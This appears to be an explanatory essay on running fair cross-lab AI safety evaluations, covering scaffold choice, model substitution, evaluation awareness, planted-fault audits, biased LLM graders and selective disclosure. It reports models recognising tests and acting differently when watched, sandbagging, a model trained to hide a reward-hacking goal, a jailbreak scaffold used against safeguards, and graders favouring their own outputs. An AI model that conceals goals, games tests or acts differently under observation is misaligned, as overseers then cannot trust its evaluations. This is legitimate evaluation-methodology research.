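A sealed plan stops a tester from swapping the questions, but the tester can still influence how well each model answers them. Lab A might let its own model reason for longer than Lab B's, or leave out a tool that Lab B's model needs. It might test last year's release of Lab B's model, or switch off the safety filters for that model only. The comparison would then be unfair even though every answer in the data was genuine.

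### How much the setup matters

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the scaffold by running the same models on the same 63 hard command-line tasks in different scaffolds. In OpenHands, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 31. In PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT 38. With so few tasks, the margin of error on each gap is about 17 percentage points, so Claude's 8-point lead in OpenHands could be luck. But switching from OpenHands to PI shifted the gap by 38 points in GPT's favor, which is too much to be luck.

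Some scaffold problems have mundane causes. PI puts no default time limit on commands, so one that hangs can block a whole run, though GPT usually set its own limits. OpenHands stops a run when a model keeps repeating the same failed action. That rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3, a Chinese model, kept sending an edit command with a required part missing. A tester could choose either scaffold in good faith without knowing which model it would penalize.

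Scores also depend on how the scaffold is connected to the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a case in which a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the test and 73.4% with the full one. A lab that spends months connecting its own model to its tests but only an afternoon connecting a rival's could accidentally produce a similar gap.

Other evidence suggests that the model usually matters more than the scaffold. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, the spread between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the spread between the best and worst scaffolds. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since no scaffold got DeepSeek V4 Pro above 10% on the 63 tasks. A bad scaffold probably won't hide a very large difference between models. But the leading labs' best models are often close, and then the scaffold can determine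 which one scores higher.

A weak setup can hurt or help the model's owner. It makes a model look incompetent in a test of useful work, but safe in a test of hacking or bioweapons skill. A hostile tester would therefore put little effort into the first kind of test and a lot into the second. Two labs that wanted to go easy on each other could use weak setups in every test of dangerous skills.

### What drug companies did with doses

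Drug companies make a similar choice when they decide how much of a competitor's drug to give patients. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) examined trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with one another. The researchers hid the drugs' names and doses in 30 abstracts from company-funded trials and asked two physicians which drug each abstract favored. In 27 of the 30, it was the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid for them.

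The researchers then read the full reports for possible causes. Risperidone works best at about 4 to 8 mg a day, and higher doses add side effects but no benefit. Its maker used 2 to 6 mg in some trials, while competitors' trials often allowed 10 or 12 mg. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20 mg. In the psychiatric drug trials that Oostrom studied, sponsors also tended to pick weaker drugs to compete against.

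These choices have close counterparts in AI testing, where elicitation plays the part of the dose.

| In a drug trial | In a test of AI models |
|---|---|
| A dose too low to work well | A short reasoning setting or a small token budget |
| A dose high enough to cause extra side effects | Far more jailbreak attempts on the rival's model than on one's own |
| A dose that rises slowly in a short trial | A time limit that expires before a slower model finishes |
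| A weak competitor | The rival's old or cheap model |

It is less clear that the doses produced the bias. Heres and colleagues called most of the problems subtle and said they had no proof that any of them had changed a result. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (2009) pooled 78 trials with 13,558 participants, using outcome measures fixed in advance. It detected no effect of dose, and an effect of sponsorship for only one pair of drugs. Its researchers suggested that the bias was mostly in the companies' abstracts, whereas Oostrom mostly blamed unpublished trials.

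In Oostrom's data, the bias is larger between competitors. The 49% advantage for a maker's own drug rose to 83% when Oostrom used only differences among company-funded trials, probably because each funder's bias favored its own drug. So the drug trials are good evidence that rivals' comparisons favor whoever runs them, but weak evidence that dosing is the reason. For AI, the evidence on elicitation is more direct, because Li and colleagues changed the scaffold and kept the tasks the same.

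Heres and colleagues proposed that a company ask its competitor what dose to use, since the competitor knows its own drug best. Failing that, the company could consult outside experts and name them in its report.

### Who should choose the setup

In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI says that it gives evaluators specific advice on getting the most out of its models. It also asks anyone testing their capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding scaffold. A rival might not know, for example, that GPT-5.5 does better in hacking tests when the scaffold uses compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model keeps the relevant details.

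But owners can abuse this arrangement. In a test of dangerous skills, an owner benefits from recommending a weak setup. In a test of harmful requests, it could supply a system prompt that no customer uses, telling the model to refuse anything doubtful. Even an owner's honest advice may not produce the model's best score. Across the three sets of tasks that Li and colleagues used, Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, never gave GPT its best score. Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, gave Claude its best score on two sets but trailed OpenHands by 8 points on the third.

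Letting the tester choose the setup brings in ideas that the owner may not have had, or may not have wanted anyone to try. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build a custom attack scaffold that kept a successful jailbreak in place from turn to turn. The jailbreak worked across the malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. This kind of testing is also closer to real misuse, since a criminal wouldn't ask OpenAI for recommended settings. The drawback is that a rival lab could build such a tool for its competitor's model and try only simple prompts on its own model.

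The choice of a shared scaffold can still favor one side. OpenAI suggests Codex as an example for comparing coding agents. Codex is open source, so anyone can inspect it, but a competitor might reasonably object to using OpenAI's software. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored about 7 points lower in Claude Code than the model's average and the scaffold's average would predict.

Li and colleagues' results on the 63 tasks show how much depends on this decision.

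| Setup | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in OpenHands | 57% | 49% | Claude, by 8 points |
| Both in PI | 30% | 60% | GPT, by 30 points |
| Each in its own company's scaffold | 49% | 56% | GPT, by 6 points |
| Each in the best of five scaffolds | 57% | 60% | GPT, by 3 points |

Anthropic could truthfully publish just the first row, and OpenAI just the second. Only the gap in the second row is larger than its margin of error, so a reader who saw all four rows would conclude that the models are hard to tell apart unless both run in PI.

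The best option is therefore to run several setups and report them all, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends for evaluating the underlying model. SPEC, a computer industry body that publishes tests of processor speed, has a similar system. Under its *CPU 2026 Run and Reporting Rules*, testers produce a "base" result by preparing every program in a suite with the same options. They may also produce a "peak" result by tuning the options for each program, but anyone who publishes must disclose the base result.

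Rival labs could test each model in a shared setup, then also report results from the owner's recommended setup and the strongest one the tester could find. The tester should state in the plan, before testing begins, which of these setups decides the main conclusion. It should choose the strongest setup using practice tasks, because picking the best of several final scores would reward luck, and it should spend equal hours on each model.

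Extra runs are cheap for companies of this size. At the prices Li and colleagues paid, running GPT on all 63 tasks cost about $290 in PI and $1,260 in the scaffold where GPT was most expensive. Engineers' time probably costs more, since somebody has to connect each additional scaffold properly.

### What a valid run has to record

OpenAI's playbook says an outside evaluator should disclose the claim under test, the tasks, and the model, along with its reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards. The evaluator should also give the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money, and explain how they tried to draw out the behavior. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, OpenAI wants the evaluator to call the result a lower bound.

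Li and colleagues requested "high" reasoning in every scaffold but warned that the same word may not mean the same amount of thinking. The two labs should therefore publish how many tokens each model used as well as the reasoning setting. They should also test both models with safety filters on, to compare the products, and again with the filters off, to compare the underlying models.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to look for five problems that can distort a score:

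- The model gets credit through a shortcut, as happened in METR's test of GPT-5.4.
- It refuses tasks, which can make it look less capable than it is.
- It has already seen the answers in training or can find them online.
- The task is broken, for instance because a file is missing.
- It deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

A tester could shade the results by looking for these problems in only one model. If Lab A reruns every broken task for its own model but counts Lab B's as failures, the gap between their scores will reflect that unequal treatment. Both models need the same checks, and testers need to read the same number of transcripts from each. OpenAI's list would have required Anthropic to describe the text-only scaffolds it used in 2025, though Anthropic did so voluntarily. The list is less useful for catching a dishonest owner, because it gives testers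 no way to confirm that the model behind the API is the one the public uses.

### Checking what the owner supplied

A model's owner knows which account belongs to its rival, so it could quietly send that account's requests to a more cautious version of the model or add a filter that customers don't have. Even when nobody is cheating, the model that answers may not be the one named in the request. Li and colleagues pinned each model to its maker's own service and disabled substitutions, but a different DeepSeek model still handled the images in four tasks because that was the company's standard practice.

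The first check is to record the full version identifier with every answer. This catches accidental version mix-ups and gives the tester a written statement to hold the owner to, but the owner produces the identifier and could set it to anything.

A stronger check is to send some of the prompts through ordinary customer accounts that the owner can't link to the tester. Suppose the version supplied to the tester complies with 10% of harmful requests and the public version complies with 20%. Sending 196 independent prompts through each route would reveal the difference four times out of five, by the formula in the previous section. The labs would have to permit this in their contract, because the owner's monitoring may otherwise suspend an account that sends harmful requests. This check doesn't work for a version whose safeguards the owner has relaxed for the test, because customers can't get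 that version.

The third check is to repeat part of the test after release. This matters most if the owner supplied an unreleased model, because testers can't reach it through a customer account. SPEC applies the same principle to computers. A company may publish results for a system that isn't yet on sale, but customers must be able to get the parts within a set time, and others must be able to reproduce the result. A lab could promise to keep the tested version available for a few months, so that nobody mistakes an honest update for a substitution.

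Owners can also fix their model's answers to the particular prompts a tester used without fixing the underlying weakness. SPEC bans equivalent tricks, which it calls "benchmark specials", including any software that detects a benchmark by its name. It still had to flag more than 2,500 results, according to ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, because Intel's compiler, the software that turns source code into a running program, had used prior knowledge of one benchmark. ServeTheHome compared an affected result with one from a newer, faster chip whose compiler lacked the trick. The newer chip won all ten tests except the one the trick had targeted.

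After the owner announces a fix, the tester can check whether it generalizes by running the old prompts again along with new ones from the same pool. If the model now complies with 1% of the old prompts and 12% of the new ones, the owner has fitted the fix to the old prompts. This check works only if the tester withheld some prompts from the owner.

An owner can also accept a setup, wait for the scores, and object only if they are bad. Such late objections are common in medicine. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* describes how, after CATIE, a large US trial of schizophrenia drugs, some critics argued that the less successful drugs had lost because their doses were too low. The criticism had some basis, since the typical dose of ziprasidone was 30% below what was considered equivalent to the dose of olanzapine, which did better. Oostrom describes a longer quarrel over the herbal remedy St. John's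 wort. A trial by Pfizer, which sold a competing antidepressant, found that the herb didn't work for major depression, and its report criticized earlier research for using inadequate doses of the comparison drugs. Critics then objected that Pfizer's patients had been too ill for the herb to help.

The lab that owns the model should approve its setup in writing before the runs. It should still be allowed to object afterward, because a late objection can be correct. If it does, the tester can repeat the test on fresh prompts with the owner's preferred setup and publish both results. The rerun gives the owner a way to test a real complaint but little reason to object just to stall.

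### Models that recognize tests

Even with an honest owner, a model may behave differently because it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each company's newest model scored highest among its own models, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.89 and GPT-5.4 at 0.83. Both companies have since released stronger models, which can probably do better.

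This shows that models can recognize tests when asked to, and other evidence shows them doing so unprompted. The Information reports in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested* that Anthropic found its Mythos model mentioned being tested more often than its predecessors did. OpenAI's playbook describes a test in which Apollo Research let GPT-5.5 understand that high scores might lead its developers to remove skills or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with none when Apollo removed that pressure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

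Test recognition can make equally safe models look very different. Suppose two models each misbehave 20% of the time when they treat a situation as real and 2% of the time when they recognize a test. If Lab A's model recognizes 80% of the tests, it will misbehave in 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6% of them. If Lab B's model recognizes 30%, it will misbehave in 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6%. Lab B's model would appear more than twice as bad only because it recognizes fewer tests. A lab's own model may have an unfair advantage because its training data could have included the lab's usual test formats.

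Labs could report how often each model recognized the tests, but that figure is also easy to shade. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that using one fixed set of questions for every model could understate a model's score by up to 0.08, more than the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Every model also tended to judge conversations written by Claude as more like real use, so the source of the real transcripts affected the results. The researchers recommend choosing the questions separately for each model and using real transcripts from the same company's models. Counting how often a model mentions a test is simpler but misses recognition the model doesn't put into words.

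More realistic tests help somewhat. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a scaffold that imitates a coding assistant at work inside an AI company. When researchers ran real tasks through it, Claude models couldn't reliably tell the results from genuine use. But the models could still pick out the alignment tests when asked, apparently because the tasks themselves looked suspicious. UK AISI found no sabotage by any of the three models it tested, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

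Rival labs should be cautious about ranking models on tests of misbehavior. They can use the same realistic scaffold for both models and report how often each model recognizes that it is being tested alongside the results. If one model recognizes far more of the tests than the other, the comparison may have failed.

### Planting a known fault

When a tester reports no problems, the model may be safe, the tester may not have looked hard enough, or it may have chosen not to report what it found. One way to tell which is to give the tester a model with a fault that someone else already knows about.

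*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how Anthropic tried this on its own researchers. One team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden goal of pleasing the reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training. The team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. It taught Claude about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. Claude also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits. The team also trained Claude never to admit that it had this goal.

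Four other teams investigated the model without knowing how the first team had trained it. After an open-ended search, they received one example of its odd behavior and had to explain the cause and list related behaviors. Three teams succeeded, mainly by finding the training documents that described the errors. In the best-performing team, one researcher found them in 90 minutes. The fourth team, the only one without access to the training data, failed. Anthropic cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and noted that a real fault might not be explained so neatly by a few documents.

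Still, the result is discouraging for rival labs, because a competitor testing through an API has the same limited access as the fourth team. If it reports no hidden goals, readers need to know whether its methods could have found one with that much access. The tester can check this by planting a fault in a model, but only if it has the same access to the faulty model as to the real one.

An arbiter could give the tester several models under code names, one of them with a planted fault. The tester would file its report before learning which one. Including an unaltered model would show whether the tester reports faults in every model. If the tester missed the planted fault, the arbiter could read the tester's logs to see whether it had failed to find the fault or had found it and left it out of the report.

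A few planted faults can expose a tester that misses everything, but they can't measure its skill precisely. The automated auditor's seven out of ten, for example, is consistent with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. The planted faults also have to resemble ordinary ones. Otherwise a lenient tester could recognize a planted fault, report it, and stay silent about a real one.

Who plants the fault also matters. The owner is best able to train one into its model, but it could choose a fault too subtle to find in order to embarrass the tester, or tip the tester off if the two labs are protecting each other. The arbiter could instead pass the tester's requests to the owner's model and secretly add a system prompt that causes the bad behavior. The resulting fault is shallower than a trained one, but adding it takes almost no work and the arbiter doesn't need to tell the owner.

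## Grading the answers without favour

After both models have answered under fair conditions, someone has to decide which answers are failures. Even if two labs agree on every prompt and setting, Lab A could still come out ahead by marking Lab B's answers more strictly than its own.

### From answers to scores

Graders work from written criteria, often called a rubric. The simplest rubrics are yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer would help someone commit a crime. Others use a scale. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool in which a model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows a behavior such as sabotage. Anthropic counted scores of 7 or more as showing the behavior, so a slightly stricter grader could fail many conversations that would otherwise score just below 7.

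Human graders are slow and often disagree. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), three trained people rated each of more than 5,000 answers for qualities such as helpfulness. All three agreed 81% of the time, but mostly because high marks were common. Their agreement averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Model graders are cheap and can mark thousands of answers in an hour. In Bloom, Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations. Anthropic then used this grader to compare 16 models from several developers. But the team had refined the grading instructions by studying Claude's mistakes, and 40 conversations covering 12 behaviors are too few to show whether Claude marks one company's models more harshly than another's.

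Answers that neither refuse nor comply are the hardest to grade. Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's messages in secret, and the model suggests talking to the partner about trust. This answer fails if the grader checks for a refusal, but passes if the grader checks whether it helped the user spy. In 2025, OpenAI's grader wrongly failed answers of this kind, more often for Claude than for OpenAI's own models.

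*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) lists other awkward cases, including partial help and help with a safety warning. Its two model graders sorted answers into three categories, but agreed much more often on borderline answers when the researchers reduced the categories to safe and unsafe. Rival labs could do the same by marking only whether an answer is harmful and counting refusals separately.

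### Experts and the side that hires them

Lawyers have long suspected that expert witnesses favour whoever hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that court records can't show whether this is true, because lawyers may choose experts who already agree with them.

Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues avoided this problem in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files, and told each one, at random, that they were working for either the prosecution or the defense. Each expert then rated four sex offenders on two standard measures of risk.

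*Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the same offenders as more dangerous. The bias was much larger on the more subjective measure, which asks for judgments about traits such as remorse, than on the one that mostly counts facts such as age and past convictions.

These experts had little to gain from either outcome, whereas a lab employee who marks a competitor's answers may own shares in their employer. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that bias can also arise without greed, because people hired by one side start to feel part of a team and notice the evidence that fits its case. Asking graders to be fair probably won't fix this. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* cites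 surveys in which forensic evaluators believed willpower could correct bias, and saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves.

### Whether models favor their own answers

A model used as a grader may favour text like its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. When asked to choose the better of two unlabelled summaries, each model tended to choose its own. If two models each prefer their own summary of the same article, one of them must be wrong. GPT-4 could also identify its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Training models to get better at this also increased their preference for their own work.

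Sometimes a model prefers its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with math, factual and coding questions that have known answers. When the largest Qwen model compared its own math answer with another model's and only one was correct, about 97% of its votes for itself were right. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

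Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that graders choose their own wrong answers out of confusion rather than favoritism, since a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer is right. They replaced the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and graders often chose that one too. Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after accounting for this. Some models still had a clear bias. On one set of factual questions, the largest Qwen model chose its own wrong answers 19 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers.

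Precise criteria don't fully prevent models from favouring their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether computer code would pass specific tests, whose results a program could check. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when code had failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark it as passing if GPT-5 had written the code as if an unrelated model had. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100.

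GPT-5 may have misread its own code for the same reason it wrote the bug. If Lab A's grader overlooks the mistakes that Lab A's model tends to make, Lab B's model will look worse by comparison, whether or not the grader recognizes anyone's writing. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings to control for answer quality and still found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same company.

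Other studies found little or no bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, reports that changing the grader altered the comparisons between models no more than repeating the same grading did. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores from model scores and found no preference for related models. Bias also varies between models, and some underrate themselves. Most of this research concerns quality rather than safety, and CAREBench offers hope that safety grading is less vulnerable to bias. But a lab shouldn't assume this when it can cheaply regrade the same answers with another company's model.

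### How a grader can create a gap

Suppose both labs' models truly fail on 10% of prompts. The grader catches 90% of the failures from each model, a figure known as its sensitivity. It also wrongly fails 2% of Lab A's good answers and 6% of Lab B's, perhaps because Lab B's model prefers a polite change of subject to a flat refusal. These two figures are its false-positive rates. For every 1,000 answers, the results would be:

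| | Lab A's model | Lab B's model |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 100 | 100 |
| Failures the grader catches | 90 | 90 |
| Good answers it wrongly fails | 18 | 54 |
| Failures reported | 108 | 144 |

The labs would report failure rates of 10.8% and 14.4% for two equally safe models, a gap of 3.6 points. Running more prompts would make this worse, because the margin of error would shrink while the false gap remained.

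The labs can correct the rates if they know how often the grader errs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For Lab A's model, this gives (10.8% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 8.8 ÷ 88 = 10%. For Lab B's, it gives (14.4% − 6%) ÷ (90% − 6%) = 8.4 ÷ 84 = 10%, so the gap between the two models disappears.

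This works only if the labs measure the grader's errors separately for each model. If they used the average false-positive rate of 4% for both, the corrected rates would be 7.9% and 12.1%, and the false gap would grow to 4.2 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One grader's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points.

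### How many answers people need to mark

To measure the grader's errors, people have to mark a random sample of each model's answers without its help. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error on the gap between the two models, using the variance formula from Lee and colleagues. It assumes that the grader also marks 10,000 answers from each model and all the answers are independent.

| Answers marked by people, per model | Margin using only those marks | Margin using the corrected grader |
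|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.3 points | ±6.8 points |
| 500 | ±3.7 points | ±3.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.6 points | ±2.4 points |

With 500 human marks per model, the labs could usually tell a true gap of 5 points from a grading error. But the 10,000 machine-graded answers narrow the margin of error by only half a point. Lee and colleagues tried seven model graders on a popular set of chatbot comparisons, and none gave a corrected result more precise than the human marks alone.

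People could therefore mark a whole test of moderate size. The earlier plan calls for 1,505 answers from each of two models, or 3,010 in total. At two minutes each, one person would need about 100 hours to mark them. Model graders are more useful for transcripts that run to hundreds of pages, or for searching huge numbers of answers for a rare failure.

The correction can also fail completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that reported no failures in a batch where people had confirmed 23. No formula could recover those failures from the grader's results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the error rates on a set of films from only three examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

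Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++. It starts from the human marks for each model and adjusts them using the machine's marks, giving the machine less weight when it is less accurate. For the biology questions, this correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's error rates for each model and making weaker claims if those rates are high or differ greatly between models.

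### Agreeing on criteria and hiding the author

The labs should start by agreeing on the criteria, using sample answers from both labs' models. If all the borderline examples came from Lab A's model, the criteria would cover how that model declines, and the grader would have to guess how to score Lab B's. Older models can supply the samples, so that nobody sees the test answers early.

Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria that lower an answer's score when it meets them. Most safety criteria are of this kind (for example, "gives usable instructions for making a weapon"). The team also found less bias when they dropped the criteria on which graders often disagreed. In a safety test, that could remove the most revealing cases, so the labs should try rewording a disputed criterion before they drop it.

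Next, the arbiter should remove the models' names. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and all ten then rated the choices. Without labels, the researchers found no overall self-preference after adjusting for quality and excluding two graders that each used just two neighboring scores for at least 81% of their ratings. They then labeled some choices as "your own selection" and others as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had made the choice.

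*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found, however, that revealing the models' names slightly reduced one measure of self-preference. Perhaps some models compensate when told they are marking their own work. This finding is a weak reason to reveal the names, since nobody can predict which models will compensate or by how much.

A lab's house style can also sway a grader. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that headings and bullet points can dominate a grading model's verdict even when the content is the same. The arbiter can convert every answer to plain text and delete phrases in which a model names itself or its maker.

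Even then, a grader may recognize its own answers by their wording. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) replaced two words in each of the grader's own answers with synonyms. The graders recognized their own work less often and became less likely to favor their own wrong answers. But when the researchers had the grader rewrite its competitor's answer so that both would have the same style, self-preference rose again, apparently because the grader could still tell which answer it agreed with.

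Removing the style from an answer doesn't remove every clue to which model gave it. The story choices in the study by Chae and colleagues contained no writing by the models, yet a simple program could identify which of the ten models had made a choice 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. People can probably do this too, since an employee who reads Claude's answers all day will know its habits.

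Heavy rewriting is also risky in a safety test, because a paraphrase could drop the one detail that makes an answer dangerous. Light edits are safer, and the arbiter can check how well they worked by asking graders, after they have marked each answer, to guess which model wrote it. If they guess right 80% of the time, the grading was not really blind, and the labs should say so in their report.

### Choosing graders and settling disagreements

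At least three models, one from each lab and one from a third developer, should grade each answer. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family of models for grading, but notes that some bias may remain because models learn from much of the same text. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among models from five developers reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Most of the improvement came from including accurate graders, so the third developer's model needs to be accurate as well as neutral.

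A panel of model graders offers little protection if the two labs want to go easy on each other, because two lenient graders out of three can outvote the third. People should therefore check a random sample of all the answers, including those that every grader passed. If they read 300 of these unanimous passes and find no failures, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all unanimous passes are really failures.

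These reviewers should see neither the models' names nor the model grader's verdict. In the film study, the marking form showed the grader's verdict, and the researchers acknowledged that this pulled people toward agreeing with it. At least some reviewers should come from outside both labs.

The labs also need a rule for settling disagreements before they see any marks. For instance, one reviewer from each lab could read every answer on which the model graders split. If the two disagree, a third reviewer chosen by the arbiter would decide. The labs should publish how often this happened for each model, and whether counting all the disputed answers as failures, or none of them, would change the conclusion.

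Either lab may want to contest a final mark. A model's owner will look for answers that graders wrongly failed and ignore those they wrongly passed, so accepting only its corrections would bias the result in its model's favour. For each contested failure, the arbiter could also have someone reread a randomly chosen pass from the same model, to give graders a chance to catch errors in both directions.

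### When analysts disagree about the same data

Even when every answer is graded correctly, analysts can draw different conclusions from the grades. In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams analyzed the same data to find out whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to nearly three times the odds.

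Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported a similar result in 2020, after 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same set of brain scans. No two teams analyzed the scans the same way. On average, about a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority on each hypothesis.

Those teams weren't competitors, and *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) attributes such disagreements to reasonable choices that add up. Analysts with a stake in the result may make equally reasonable choices that all lean the same way. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents different personas and had them analyze the same data. The agents often reached opposite conclusions that matched the beliefs they had been assigned. Most human reviewers still approved 78% of the agents' reports. Someone who read only Lab A's final report would probably not notice that the choices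 behind it all favored Lab A.

A detailed plan removes many of these choices, but some always remain, such as how to treat an answer that stops halfway through. Blind analysis keeps analysts from making those choices with the result in mind. Physicists have used it for decades. In the 1930s, Frank Dunnington needed to know an exact angle in his apparatus to calculate a property of the electron. He asked his machinist to keep the angle secret until the rest of the analysis was done, so that he couldn't steer the result toward the value he expected.

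The arbiter could hide which model did better by randomly deciding, for each scenario, whether to swap the two models' results. Renaming the models X and Y wouldn't be enough, because each lab knows roughly how often its own model fails and could recognise it. Swapping scrambles the difference between the models but preserves the blank answers, the odd cases and the overlap between similar prompts. The labs would write and test their analysis programs on the scrambled data, hand them in, and then run them once on the real data.

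Both labs should receive the same complete logs, including every prompt, answer, error message and mark, and analyze them separately. If one finds a gap of 2 points and the other a gap of 6, they can compare their programs line by line until they find the choice responsible. They may then agree that one of them made a mistake. If both choices are defensible, the result depends on which one a reader prefers.

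AI agents have made separate analyses cheap. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude agents tested six hypotheses about financial markets in about 25 hours for $1,558, and disagreed about as much as human teams do. An arbiter could commission a similar exercise to see how often Lab B's model comes out worse under different reasonable analytical choices. The arbiter should use agents from several developers and check their work, because 150 copies of Claude may all make the same mistake.

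## Publishing all the results in fair words

After the analysis, both labs have all the scores. They can still mislead people by publishing only some of them or by describing them unfairly. Economists have worked out when a company can get away with leaving results out, and medical researchers have measured how often results are left out and how much the wording matters.

### When silence gives a lab away

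In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller may end up revealing bad news about a product even if no law requires it. Suppose many labs test their own models for safety and get scores from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. A lab can publish its score or say nothing, but it can't lie. If buyers drew no conclusion from silence, they would assume a silent lab's model was average and give it a 50. Every lab with a score above 50 would therefore publish.

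Buyers would then realize that the labs that hadn't published all scored below 50, with an average of 25. Labs with scores above 25 would publish to avoid being taken for worse than they are. The average of the remaining labs would fall to 12.5, and this would continue until only a lab with a score of 0 had no reason to publish.

This works only if buyers know that each lab has a score. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence is much safer when they don't. Suppose that 75 labs out of 100 have run the test and 25 have nothing to publish. Buyers can't tell a lab that is hiding a bad score from one of those 25, so the labs that ran the test will publish any score above 33 and hide the rest.

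Fifty labs publish no score. Of these, 25 never ran the test, and their models would average 50. The other 25, a third of the labs that ran it, scored below 33 and averaged about 17. The average for all 50 is 33, so buyers will rate any silent lab at 33. A lab that scored 10 therefore gains 23 points by not publishing its score. If buyers knew that 99 labs in 100 had run the test, the score below which labs gain by staying silent would fall to about 9.

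People who read AI companies' announcements are usually in the position Dye described. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which came out without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics. The companies probably left these scores out because the best models now get almost everything right on both tests. But a company might also omit a score to save money or to avoid an unflattering comparison, and readers can't tell the reason just from seeing that the score is missing.

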